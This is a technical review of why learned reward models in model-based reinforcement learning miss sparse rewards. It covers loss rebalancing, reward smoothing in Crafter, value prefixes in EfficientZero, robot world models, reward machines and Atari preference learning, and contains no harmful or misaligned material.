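DreamerV3's encoder learns from image reconstruction as well as from reward prediction. A 64 by 64 pixel color image contains 12,288 numbers to reconstruct, while the reward is a single number. If the training loss adds up the errors on all these numbers, the encoder can reduce it more by capturing the texture of the desk than by recording whether a block has touched the bin.

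*HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured this imbalance in DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, and found that the reward loss was about a hundredth of the image loss. It also tested multiplying the reward loss by 1, 10 or 100 on three simulated robot-arm tasks: pulling a lever, pulling a handle and hammering a screw. Increasing the weight let the agent learn from much less experience.

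To find out why, Ma and colleagues trained agents on the same fixed set of 250,000 recorded steps, so that differences in exploration could not affect the result. In one recorded attempt, the arm failed to lift the lever. The model trained with the default weight on the reward loss had learned to associate the arm's movement with the lever's, and predicted both the lever's motion and the reward incorrectly. The model trained with the reward loss multiplied by 100 tracked whether the lever had moved. The researchers then trained a separate network to recover the true positions of objects from each world model's state. This network made smaller errors when the world model had been trained with more weight on the reward loss.

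Their method, HarmonyDream, sets the weights automatically. For each loss $L_i$ it learns a positive number $\sigma_i$ and minimises

$$\sum_i \left[\frac{L_i}{\sigma_i} + \log(1+\sigma_i)\right].$$

Dividing by $\sigma_i$ reduces the influence of large losses, and the logarithm stops $\sigma_i$ from growing indefinitely. For example, if the reward loss is 1 and the image loss is 100, their contributions settle at about 0.62 and 0.99. The 1 inside the logarithm prevents very small losses from getting enormous weights, which made training unstable in an earlier form of the method.

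HarmonyDream raised success rates or returns by 10 to 69 percentage points on visual robot tasks. DreamerV2 learned no useful policy on two of the harder tasks, Push and Assembly, while the rebalanced version succeeded more than 75% of the time on Push and more than 90% on Assembly.

DreamerV3's two-hot loss makes the reward loss larger, but Ma and colleagues found that the reward loss was still much smaller than the image loss, and only about a hundredth of its size on the visually complex RLBench tasks. In their own rerun, DreamerV3's mean score on 26 Atari games was 108% of the human score, and adding HarmonyDream raised it to 136.5%. Judging by the published scores, Gopher alone accounts for about half of this increase. The median also rose, from 42% to 67%, so other games improved too.

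Giving all the weight to rewards does not work either. With the reward weight fixed at 100, removing the image loss raised the reward prediction error from 0.379 to 0.416. Learning to reconstruct images helps the encoder identify objects, which the reward model uses.

These experiments show that image reconstruction can degrade reward predictions, but they are weaker evidence about rare bonuses. The lever example looks more like a false reward than a missed one, since the model imagined movement that never happened. Ma and colleagues also used dense rewards for RLBench and their Minecraft task, so the model got some information about reward at almost every step. A bonus that appears once in a hundred steps has even less influence on the encoder, so image reconstruction could plausibly have crowded it out at the desk. Running HarmonyDream there without smoothing would test this.

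### Which causes the evidence separates

Enlarging the reward network made almost no difference, which is the clearest negative result. The rarity of rewards probably contributed to the zero predictions, since oversampling helped, although the extra practice near completions could account for some of that improvement.

It is much harder to separate the effects of uncertain timing, averaging on the compressed scale and crowding out by images. Smoothing acts on all three, since it also strengthens the reward signal that reaches the encoder. It eases the shortage of examples too, because each bonus now produces several nonzero targets. Smoothing outperformed oversampling, but that does not show that timing was the remaining cause.

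Uncertain timing and the averaging of compressed values probably also work together to turn a well-learned 10% chance into a prediction near zero. If the model knew exactly when the bonus would arrive, compression would do no harm, because a certain reward of 300 would still be predicted as 300. If the program averaged uncompressed values, uncertain timing would only spread the predicted bonus over several steps.

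Because of the two-hot design, someone could easily check for the cause by running a trained reward model on a stored episode and inspecting the bucket probabilities around a missed bonus. If the probabilities near 300 add up to about one across the neighbouring steps, the model has learned that the bonus exists, and the conversion to a single number is discarding it. Changing that conversion might then fix the prediction without retraining. If the probabilities near 300 are close to zero everywhere, the model hasn't learned the bonus, and the number of examples and the content of the encoded state become more likely causes.

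The same explanation may not hold in every environment. In the survival game Crafter, most sparse rewards are worth 1, and compression barely affects such small numbers. A 10% chance of a reward of 1 is predicted as 0.07 instead of 0.1. Ma and colleagues gained little in Crafter by rebalancing the losses, and they attribute this to the game's clear images and distinct objects. DreamerV3's reward model still missed most of the game's sources of reward, although Lee and colleagues describe the game as deterministic and fully observable.

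Crafter has a different source of ambiguity, because it rewards each achievement only the first time in an episode. The first drink of water earns 1, and later drinks earn no achievement bonus. To predict this reward, the world model has to remember whether the agent has already drunk during the episode. If its memory does not retain that fact, the model cannot distinguish the first drink from the later ones, and the average reward across all of them is close to zero.

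## Better reward prediction and lower scores in Crafter

On three of their four tasks, Lee and colleagues found that smoothing improved both the reward predictions and the agent's performance. In the fourth, the survival game Crafter, smoothing also improved the predictions, but the policies trained with Gaussian and uniform smoothing performed clearly worse than plain DreamerV3, so missed rewards alone cannot explain the lower scores.

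### What the game rewards

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a small two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Every episode has a new map of 64 by 64 cells. The agent sees the area around it, nine cells wide and seven high, and its inventory and levels of health, food, water and rest. It chooses among 17 actions. The episode ends when the agent's health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

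Crafter has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond, and many depend on others. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one regained. Unlike the desk, the game has no dense reward for getting closer to the next goal.

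The missed rewards in Crafter are weak evidence for Lee and colleagues' claim that reward models omit sparse rewards even when nothing is hidden or random. They call the game deterministic and fully observable, but Hafner describes creatures that move at random, a view that becomes noisy at night, and a map that is mostly out of sight. The game is deterministic only in the sense that a seed fixes all the random events in advance, and the agent never sees the seed. Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, also treat a near-copy of the game as random and partially observed. *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023) points out that the reward also depends on the past, because only the first completion of each achievement counts.

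The timing, at least, is clearer than at the desk. When the agent collects wood, the inventory shows it at once.

### An easier test after smoothing

To measure reward prediction, Lee and colleagues counted a hit if the model predicted more than half the target reward at the exact step of an achievement. Plain DreamerV3 missed most of the rewards. The model trained on smoothed rewards had a higher hit rate on 15 of 19 achievements, leaving out three that neither agent ever reached.

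Smoothing makes a hit easier to score because it lowers the target. Without smoothing, the target is 1 and a hit requires a prediction above 0.5. Gaussian smoothing with $\sigma = 3$, the setting for Crafter, lowers the peak to about 0.13, so a prediction of 0.07 is enough. A prediction of 0.3 therefore counts as a hit only for the model trained with smoothing.

Smoothing also means that mistimed predictions can count as hits. A model that predicts the smoothed reward three steps late still outputs about 0.08 at the right step, which counts as a hit, while a plain model that predicts a sharp spike one step late scores a miss. If two achievements happen close together, such as placing a table and then making a pickaxe beside it, their smoothed rewards overlap, and a prediction prompted by one may count as a hit for the other.

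The measure also ignores steps that have no reward. A model that predicted 0.1 at every step would score a hit on nearly every achievement but be useless for training. Lee and colleagues' plots of whole episodes also show the smoothed model predicting more of the rewards, so the improvement is probably real. The hit rates do not show how large it is.

A missed reward may also harm the policy less in Crafter than in the earlier example of the stalled arm at the desk. There, finishing a task meant giving up dense reward, so the predicted bonus had to be large enough to compensate. In Crafter, an agent beside a tree gives up very little by collecting wood. Even a predicted reward of 0.2 could make collecting it worthwhile, although that prediction would be a miss under the measure. If so, smoothing had less to fix in Crafter, and any harm it did would be easier to see.

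### Rewards that arrive too early

Lee and colleagues suspect that false rewards caused the lower scores. The Gaussian and uniform kernels place part of each reward before the achievement, so the reward model has to predict what the agent is about to do. In a game with many sources of reward, it may often predict a reward that never comes.

This can mislead a policy. Suppose the kernel moves half of each reward one step earlier. The agent is standing beside a table with enough wood for a pickaxe, and in half of the stored episodes that reach this point, it makes one next. The best prediction for standing there is 0.25, because there is a 50% chance of receiving half the reward. The best prediction for making the pickaxe is 0.5.

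For the policy that produced those episodes, the predicted total is correct on average. The policy receives a predicted 0.25 for standing there and, half the time, another 0.5, which averages 0.5 in total and matches its true average reward. But the predictions are wrong for other policies. One that always makes the pickaxe would receive a predicted 0.75 instead of 1. One that walks away would receive 0.25 instead of 0, and if the model predicted this reward again at each visit, ten visits would give the policy 2.5 even if it never made a pickaxe.

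The model in this example fits its data perfectly but still predicts a false reward, because the smoothed target depends on what the agent does next and the new policy acts differently. If the agent repeats this behavior in the real game, the failed visits enter the replay buffer and the predicted reward should fall. Lee and colleagues find that reward models can adapt as the policy changes, but the correction takes time. Meanwhile, the policy may find another achievement for which the model predicts reward before the agent completes it.

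To test their explanation, Lee and colleagues split the uniform kernel into two one-sided versions. The past-only kernel averages the current reward with the previous four, so the reward starts at the achievement and continues for four more steps. The future-only kernel averages the current reward with the next four, so the reward starts four steps before the achievement and ends at it. The table compares both with the symmetric kernel, assuming that kernel used its standard nine-step window.

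| Kernel | When the reward appears | Share that arrives early | Performance among the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-only | At the achievement and for 4 steps after | 0% | Best |
| Symmetric | From 4 steps before to 4 steps after | 44% | Second |
| Future-only | From 4 steps before to the achievement | 80% | Worst |

Performance fell as the early share rose, as their explanation predicts. Kernel width cannot explain the ranking, because the widest kernel came second. Lee and colleagues also plotted five evaluation episodes, in which the symmetric and future-only kernels led to more false rewards than the past-only kernel or no smoothing. The unsmoothed model produced few false rewards but missed many real ones.

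This is fairly good evidence that early rewards lowered the scores, but it is less clear that they did so only through false predictions. Under the future-only kernel, 80% of the reward arrives before the action that earns it, so the action adds little. In the pickaxe example, the predicted difference between making the pickaxe and walking away is 0.5, while the real difference is 1. This weakens the training signal even if the agent never returns to collect the false reward.

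Lee and colleagues report that the moving average, which also uses only past rewards, did better in Crafter than the symmetric kernels. But their formula and printed code differ in how much they smooth. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the formula leaves 30% of a reward at its original step, while the code leaves 70%. If they ran the printed code, the moving average smoothed the rewards only lightly, which could explain its mild effect in Crafter and its smaller gains in the desk environment. The one-sided uniform kernels are therefore a better test of the effect of early rewards.

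Early rewards did not cause the same trouble at the desk, plausibly because a moving arm is more predictable. When the arm is pushing a block that is about to reach the bin, the bonus usually follows. An agent beside a table in Crafter can do something entirely different at the next step. The desk also has only three bonuses, in a fixed order, so there are fewer chances to predict the wrong one.

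### What the optimality proofs cover

Smoothing changes the rewards an agent trains on, so it could in principle change which policy is best. For past-only kernels, Lee and colleagues prove that it does not. They use a theorem on *potential-based reward shaping* that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. The theorem concerns a modified reward of the form

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

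where the *potential* $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state. When these rewards are added up with discounting, the potential gained at one step cancels at the next. What remains is the original return minus $\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the starting state. Every policy begins from the same state, so the subtraction affects them all equally and the best policy stays the best.

Past-only smoothing fits this form because it works like payment in instalments. Let $B_t$ be the reward that the agent has earned before step $t$ but not yet received. Ignoring discounting, the smoothed reward is

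$$\tilde r_t = r_t + B_t - B_{t+1},$$

which is potential-based shaping with $\Phi = -B$. If the past-only kernel spreads an achievement's reward of 1 over five steps, the agent receives 0.2 at once and is owed 0.8, which arrives over the next four steps whatever it does. It cannot collect an instalment without first earning the achievement.

The proof defines the state as the whole history of the episode, since the reward given at each step depends on recent rewards. It also makes the later portions of each reward slightly larger to offset discounting. The printed code leaves out this adjustment, but over four steps at a discount factor of 0.997 the difference is only about 1%. The end of an episode is a bigger exception, because an agent that unlocks an achievement on its last step receives 0.2 and never gets the rest.

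The main text of the paper says there is no theoretical guarantee for kernels that use future rewards, because the smoothed reward then depends on the policy. But the appendix offers a proof that smoothing with any kernel preserves the best policy. The proof shows that the smoothed and original rewards of a finished episode have the same discounted sum, and concludes that any policy that maximises one must also maximise the other.

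The equality fails near the end of an episode, where the kernel reuses the last reward. With nine-step uniform smoothing and no discounting, a reward on the final step is weighted by about 1.67 and a reward on the step before by about 0.67. Crafter episodes often end with the agent's death, so smoothing can magnify the small penalty for losing the last health points.

Apart from such edge effects, the appendix shows that ranking policies by the smoothed rewards of finished episodes gives the right order. DreamerV3 instead trains the actor on 16-step imagined rollouts, with rewards that the model predicts before the rest of the episode has happened. As the pickaxe example shows, those predictions can have the right total for the old policy and the wrong total for a new one. Training needs to compare the two policies, so the equal-return argument doesn't guarantee that it will favor the better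 one. The main text's disclaimer therefore describes how the kernels behave inside DreamerV3 better than the appendix does.

Even the stronger result for past-only kernels is about the best possible policy, and agents with limited training usually fall far short of it. Li and colleagues, whose method relies on the same theorem, note that preserving the best policy does not guarantee faster learning.

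### Crafter scores in 2025 and 2026

Agents have improved a great deal in Crafter since the smoothing experiments, mostly through changes other than reward smoothing. Comparing them requires some care, because researchers report two different measures. The *reward* percentage is roughly the average success rate across the 22 achievements. The *score* is

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right)-1,$$

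where $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement $i$. The logarithm gives more weight to rare achievements. Raising the success rate for diamonds from 0% to 1% increases $1+S$ by about 3%, while raising the rate for wood from 90% to 95% increases it by only about 0.2%.

After one million steps, DreamerV3's published reward is 53.2% and its score is 14.5%. Dedieu and colleagues' agent reached a reward of 67.4% and a score of 27.9% on Craftax-classic, the near-copy of Crafter. Human experts have a reward of 65.0% and a score of 50.5%. The agent exceeded their reward but fell well below their score because it was much weaker at the harder achievements.

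Part of Dedieu and colleagues' improvement came from training the policy on real episodes as well as imagined ones, which gave it some rewards that no model had predicted. Without the real episodes, reward fell to 55.0%. That drop cannot be attributed to reward prediction alone, since real episodes also avoid errors in the predicted images. They also trained an agent with no world model or reward model, which reached 55.5%, so accurate rewards alone were evidently not enough to match their best agent.

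EMERALD, the system introduced in Burchi and Timofte's *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), scored 58.1% after ten million steps, making it the first method to exceed the human score with that budget. DreamerV3 scored between 34.9% and 39.6%, depending on its size. EMERALD kept DreamerV3's two-hot reward loss but stored a more detailed representation of the image. DreamerV3's reconstructions had sometimes left out diamonds and arrows. The difference was clearest in iron tools. DreamerV3 never made an iron pickaxe in evaluation, while EMERALD made one in 41.5% of episodes.

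A reward model may predict the reward for an object poorly if the world model fails to represent that object, so EMERALD's reward predictions may have improved too. But the result suggests that poor perception limited DreamerV3's score in Crafter, and that an agent can beat the human score without smoothed rewards or a new reward loss.

Agents that play Crafter from images still have room to improve, since *CrafterDojo* (2025) lists an expert policy that scores 97.3% when it reads the game's state directly. The full version of Craftax, which has more levels, items and enemies, is much harder. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reports a reward of 7.1% and a score of 2.4% on full Craftax after one million steps, up from Dedieu and colleagues' 5.4% and 1.5%.

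Researchers still disagree about what limits these agents when rewards are sparse. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) attributes the problem to weak exploration and trains the world model to favour outcomes with higher rewards. Li and colleagues instead say that one of the two main obstacles is that reward predictions collapse towards zero.

Evidence also conflicts on whether more accurate reward models produce better agents. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Babaeizadeh and others that found a strong correlation in tests with fixed datasets and dense rewards. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* cites more recent work that found no strong correlation, and adds that larger errors can accompany better performance. The Crafter result suggests one reason for the conflict. Average error combines missed and false rewards, so a change can reduce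 it and still give the policy more false rewards to pursue.

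## Predicting sums of rewards and rebalancing the data

Smoothing changes the rewards a model learns from. Other researchers kept the recorded rewards and changed what the model predicts or which examples it is trained on. Ye, Liu and colleagues changed the prediction in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), two years before the RoboDesk experiments, after they encountered the same timing problem in the video game Pong.

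### The exact step of a lost point

Their system, EfficientZero, plans by *Monte Carlo tree search*. From the current state it imagines many sequences of actions, extends the promising ones further, and favours the moves it has explored most. It scores a sequence of $k$ steps by

$$Q(s_t,a) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i \hat r_{t+i} + \gamma^k v_{t+k},$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $v$ the estimated value of the last state. TD-MPC scores its plans in the same way, so a missed reward distorts both.

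In the Pong example, the player on the right stands still while the ball approaches. A viewer can tell from the first image that the player will lose the point, but not at which step. Ye and colleagues note that a person would also struggle to predict the exact step, and would instead look far enough ahead to be sure of the loss. A model's errors also build up over imagined steps, so its predicted ball position may be wrong.

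The search never needs the exact step, because it uses only the sum of the rewards. Ye and colleagues call that sum the *value prefix*:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i}.$$

EfficientZero predicts the sum of rewards directly. An LSTM, a network with a memory, takes the imagined states in order and outputs the total reward so far. Training compares each output with the total recorded in the replay buffer.

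Suppose the player will lose the point, worth −1, at one of the next five steps, each equally likely. The table shows the best predictions under absolute error, ignoring discounting.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the point at this step | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Best prediction of the single reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of having lost it by now | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
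| Best prediction of the running total | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The single-step predictions add up to zero, so they miss the lost point. The predicted running total reaches −1 by the third step, when the player has more likely lost the point than not. Under squared error, the single-step predictions would be −0.2 each and would already add up to −1. The value prefix would then have a smaller advantage, because its target is certain by the fifth step while each single reward remains uncertain.

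The difference would be larger for the 300-point bonus at the desk. With ten similar steps, and rewards averaged on the compressed scale as in the January 2023 description of DreamerV3, the single-step predictions would add up to about 8. A predicted running total would be about 16 after five steps, 169 after nine and 300 after ten. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the rollout extends past the uncertain stretch. A search that stopped after five steps would still rely on the predicted total of 16, plus whatever the value function added.

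The value prefix also avoids the early rewards that seem to have done harm in Crafter. The recorded total at each step includes only rewards the agent has already received, so the target never depends on what the agent does afterwards.

### Testing the value prefix

Ye and colleagues tested EfficientZero on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each. They normalised the scores so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 1. They then removed each of their three additions to MuZero, the system they started from.

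| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without the value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| Without the off-policy correction | about 1.47 | about 0.84 |

The consistency loss trains each predicted state to match the encoding of the actual next image. The off-policy correction adjusts value targets from old episodes. Removing the value prefix did less damage than removing the consistency loss but still halved the median.

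The median is the better guide here because a few games dominate the mean. In Breakout, the full system scored 414 against a human score of 30.5, giving a normalised score of about 14.3. That game alone contributes 0.55 to the mean of 1.943, more than the difference the value prefix made to the mean.

This ablation measures how much the value prefix benefits the whole system, without isolating its effect on missed rewards. The LSTM takes the entire imagined path as input, while the ordinary predictor uses one state and action at a time, so the prefix also gives the predictor more information. A better prediction of the total can also correct false rewards as well as missed ones.

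Ye and colleagues compared a direct reward predictor with a value-prefix predictor on fixed data, so neither could benefit from better exploration. They recorded 100,000 steps of play from a half-trained Pong agent, split them into training and validation sets, and trained both predictors on the training set. The direct predictor had the lower training loss, but the value-prefix predictor had a much smaller validation error when predicting five steps ahead.

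That pattern is overfitting. The direct predictor apparently memorised when points fell in the recorded games, which was little help in new ones. In the explanations for the stalled robot arm, by contrast, the reward model settles on predictions near zero. Uncertain timing could plausibly lead to either result, depending on how much data the network has and how long it trains. The Pong test shows that exact timing makes rewards hard to predict, but it covers only one game. It also measures overall error, so we can't tell how many lost points the direct predictor missed and how many it predicted at the wrong moment.

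Ye and colleagues also remark, when discussing training with more data, that the value prefix seemed helpful early in learning and less so later. A direct predictor may stop memorising once it has seen enough games, or the value function may compensate for poor reward predictions, since its training targets include recorded rewards. The second explanation fits better with their observation that reward predictions still had large errors even with enough data. If it is right, we can infer little from the fading benefit about DreamerV3, whose critic in the 2023 design was not trained on recorded rewards.

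### Predicting eight rewards at once

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter world model that largely follows the Dreamer 4 recipe. Its reward head predicts the individual rewards for eight steps, about half a second of video, rather than their sum. It uses the same symlog two-hot encoding as DreamerV3.

Such a head gives each bonus more influence on training, because an eight-step head has a nonzero target for the bonus from eight different states, while a one-step head has only one. Training also passes the reward error back into the dynamics model, which should help that model retain information that predicts reward. But each output refers to a particular step, so the head, unlike a value prefix, has to predict the reward's timing. Hansen and Wang present the multi-step head as part of their training recipe,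 not as a remedy for missed rewards.

Hansen and Wang study *hallucination*, meaning imagined video that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. They argue that it comes mainly from gaps in the training data. Their dataset has 200 training tasks with 260 episodes each, but episodes run from 25 to 1,000 steps, so the 20 largest tasks supply 26% of the images and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. They therefore sample every task equally often, which raises the share of the smallest 20 to about a tenth. They found that this worked better than giving rare data more weight in the loss.

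Equal sampling across tasks does not make a bonus any less rare within its own task. If one step in a hundred is a success, the reward head still trains on 99 ordinary steps for each success. Oversampling at the desk, by contrast, selected sequences that contained a bonus. Hansen and Wang's three warning signals for hallucination would also fail to detect a missed reward, because they are based on the predicted state of the scene. A model could accurately predict the block landing in the bin and still predict no reward for it.

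### Successes and near misses in robot world models

Robotics researchers now use video world models to train *vision-language-action* policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The usual reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so if the reward model misses the successes, the policy has nothing to learn from. Two systems from 2026 rebalance their training data, though both mainly address false rewards, where the world model predicts a successful grasp but the real gripper would have missed the object.

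*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers two reward models. The simpler one is a small image classifier that estimates the probability of success from a generated image and gives a reward of 1 if that probability is at least 0.5. A real success that it rates at 40% therefore gets no reward. The policy learns by comparing imagined attempts within a group, so if the classifier rejects every attempt in a group, they all get the same reward and the group provides no training signal.

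The other reward model builds on Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model. It takes four consecutive images and the instruction as input and rates progress from 0 to 10. Jiang and colleagues generate the training labels automatically. States in failed attempts get 0, successful states get 10, and the states before a success get 1 to 9, with higher labels closer to the success. They then rebalance the examples across the levels so that the common levels do not dominate the rest.

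These labels resemble smoothing with future rewards. A gripper just above a banana may be labelled 8 in one recording and 0 in another, depending on whether the grasp succeeded. As in Crafter, the label depends on what the policy did next. This did no visible harm to the results. Learning was faster at first with the progress model, and both reward models led to similar final success rates.

Jiang and colleagues did not test the rebalancing separately. They used the simpler classifier in their main experiments because the progress model made imagined rollouts about three times slower. Rebalancing reward levels therefore did not contribute to their main result, a rise in average success from 40.5% to 69.5% on the LIBERO robot benchmark after starting from one demonstration per task.

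In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues started some imagined rollouts close to the point where the policy tends to fail, instead of at the beginning of the episode. Without this change, success fell from 84.2% to 81.6% on one group of tasks and from 80.8% to 77.8% on another. Practice near the likely point of failure therefore improved the policy without any change to the reward model. Oversampling may have helped the desk robot in the same way, although part of the gain in WoVR probably came from shorter rollouts, which leave less time for errors in the video to accumulate.

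*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds *near-success* recordings, in which the robot almost completes the task but fails because of a small positioning error. These recordings force the model to learn what separates a success from a close miss, but they don't make successes less rare, because they are failures. The pretraining set contains 35,000 recordings of 23 simulated tasks, and each new task needs roughly 50 successes and 50 failures.

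To test the world model, Liu and colleagues gave it a starting image and a sequence of actions, then checked whether the generated video showed the same outcome, success or failure, as the actual attempt. With near-success data, the outcomes matched in 92% and 90% of cases on two simulated tasks and in 90% on a real robot. Without that data, they matched in 60%, 66% and 54%. If half the attempts in the test succeeded, a model that always generated a success would score 50%, so the 54% on the real robot may be little better than that.

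These figures describe the video, not the predicted reward. Liu and colleagues report that the complete system's reward prediction matches the real outcome 88%, 90% and 94% of the time on the same tasks, but they don't report this for the version without near-success data. Their measure also counts missed successes and false successes as the same error. The ablation is therefore good evidence that near-success data makes imagined outcomes more accurate, but it doesn't isolate the effect on missed rewards.

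The reward head learns by squared error on rewards of 0 and 1, so its output should approximate the probability of success. Liu and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the output exceeds 0.9. This strict threshold guards against false rewards, but it might also cause more missed rewards, because it rejects a real success if the output is 0.8.

Removing the reward head lowered the video's agreement with real outcomes to 68%, 70% and 80%. Learning to predict reward evidently helped the world model represent the small differences that decide success, much as a larger reward weight helped HarmonyDream track the lever. Liu and colleagues suggest that rewards for intermediate steps could make the reward head even more accurate.

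### Rare successes in learned reward machines

The most direct evidence about rebalancing comes from a system whose reward model is a small *reward machine* instead of a neural network. A reward machine is a set of states that record progress through a task, with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. In a grid-world task called Coffee, the machine moves to a new state when the agent collects coffee and to a final state when the agent then reaches the office. Stepping on certain marked cells ends the attempt in failure.

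*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) learns such machines from records of what the agent's sensors detected. Because the sensors make mistakes, the learned machine doesn't have to explain every record. The learner searches for the machine that minimizes the length of its rules plus a penalty for each record it gets wrong. The agent then trains on the rewards that the machine assigns, so it misses any reward that depends on a transition the machine lacks.

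This method can leave out a rare success because doing so can improve its objective. In an invented example, 8 of 400 records reach the office, each unexplained record adds a penalty of 1, and the rules for the route to the office add a penalty of 12. Omitting the route adds 8 and removes 12, so the machine with the lowest total penalty has no reward for success. Earlier methods assumed perfect sensors and had to explain every record, including rare ones. A learner that tolerates noise cannot reliably tell a rare success from a sensor error.

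Parac and colleagues counter this by dividing the records into three classes (success, failure and unfinished) and weighting each record by $1/n_c$, where $n_c$ is the number of records in its class. Each class then has the same total weight. If the total penalty in the example stays at 400, the 8 successes together weigh about 133, so leaving out the route is no longer worthwhile.

When all records had equal weight in the Coffee task, the first machine captured only the transitions to avoid, because an agent moving at random hits a marked cell more often than it completes the task. Class weighting made learning faster and steadier.

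This comparison isolates a missed reward better than the Atari and robot experiments do, because only the weights differ and anyone can see which reward is missing by reading the learned machine. But it covers only one simple task, and the cause is specific to a learner that penalizes every extra rule. It supports the general point that common failures can outweigh rare successes in training, but not any particular explanation of what happened inside DreamerV3.

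The agent without class weighting also recovered on its own. Once it had learned to avoid the marked cells, its records became more informative and the machine improved. At the desk, the omission may instead have persisted because it limited exploration.

Weighting classes equally does not ensure that the model learns to reward every kind of success. Parac and colleagues construct a task that the agent can complete by reaching either A or B. The total penalty for missing successes is 10, so when each route has one record, ignoring either adds 5, while adding a rule for it adds 6. The learner therefore rewards only one route, even though both are equally common. It can switch to rewarding B alone after more records of B, then back after more records of A, and so on indefinitely. Parac and colleagues consider such cycling unlikely in practice, but class weighting cannot prevent it, because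 both routes belong to the same class.

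## Reward models trained on human preferences in Atari games

The reward models described so far learned from recorded rewards or outcomes. When nobody can write the reward down, engineers ask people to compare examples of behaviour and fit the reward model to their choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this method up to Atari games and simulated robots. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added expert demonstrations. These reward models can also miss rare rewards, but for a different reason, which is that a comparison carries information only about the two clips in it, whereas a replay buffer records a reward at every step, even if that reward is zero.

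### From choices to rewards

A contractor watches two short clips of the agent's play and picks the one in which better things happen. In the Atari games, each clip lasts 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. The contractor can also declare a tie. If the contractor marks the pair as impossible to compare, the program discards it. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 judgements per game, which covered less than 1% of the agent's play.

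They turned these choices into rewards with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a 1952 method for estimating scores from paired comparisons. It works like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. A clip's rating is the sum of the predicted rewards $\hat r$ over its steps, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

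$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(\sigma^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(\sigma^1_t) + \exp\sum_t \hat r(\sigma^2_t)}.$$

If the two sums are equal, the probability is 50%. If they are 2 and 0, it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\, y \log q + (1-y)\log(1-q) \,\big],$$

where $q$ is the predicted probability from the formula above, and $y$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 for a tie. This loss is still in use. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) starts from it and adds people's reasons for their choices.

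The loss depends only on the difference between the two clips' total predicted rewards. Because the clips are equally long, adding the same constant to every step's predicted reward doesn't change the predicted preference, so a predicted reward of zero has no fixed meaning. For a preference-trained model, a missed reward is therefore an event whose predicted reward is little higher than that of an ordinary step.

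In many of their experiments, both teams replaced the person with a *synthetic annotator*, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher game score. This let them compare the learned reward with a known correct one.

### Why comparisons barely constrain a rare reward

Suppose the reward model assigns a reward of $w$ to some event. If neither clip in a pair contains the event, $w$ does not enter the formula, and if both clips contain it once, $w$ cancels out. Such pairs would fit equally well if $w$ were 5, 0 or −5, so only pairs in which one clip contains the event and the other doesn't provide evidence about $w$.

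If an event never appears in the comparisons, its predicted reward depends on how the network generalises from similar-looking events and on any penalty for large outputs. Ibarz and colleagues used such a penalty, which pulls predictions towards zero. The reward model can therefore miss a real reward or predict a false one. The desk robot's reward model was more constrained, because its buffer contained recorded zeros for many steps that looked almost the same as the one with the bonus.

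A single comparison has little effect on the average loss. If the annotator prefers the clip with the event and the clips are otherwise equal, raising $w$ from 0 to 2 cuts the loss on that pair from 0.69 to 0.13. Averaged over 10,000 comparisons, that reduction is about 0.00006, so even a mild penalty on large outputs can outweigh it.

Both teams also assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. This reduces the influence of mistaken labels, but also that of correct labels to which the model gave a low probability. If the model gives the annotator's choice a 1% probability, the assumption reduces that label's influence on training to about 15% of what it would otherwise be. The noise-tolerant reward machines had similar difficulty distinguishing a rare success from a sensor error.

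The event may also be absent altogether. If each comparison independently has a probability $p$ of containing it, then $n$ comparisons contain none with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

If one comparison in 10,000 contains the event, a set of 10,000 comparisons includes an average of one that does, but has a 37% chance of including none. The next table gives the same calculation for other set sizes.

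| Comparisons | Chance that none contains the event |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 74% |
| 5,500 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

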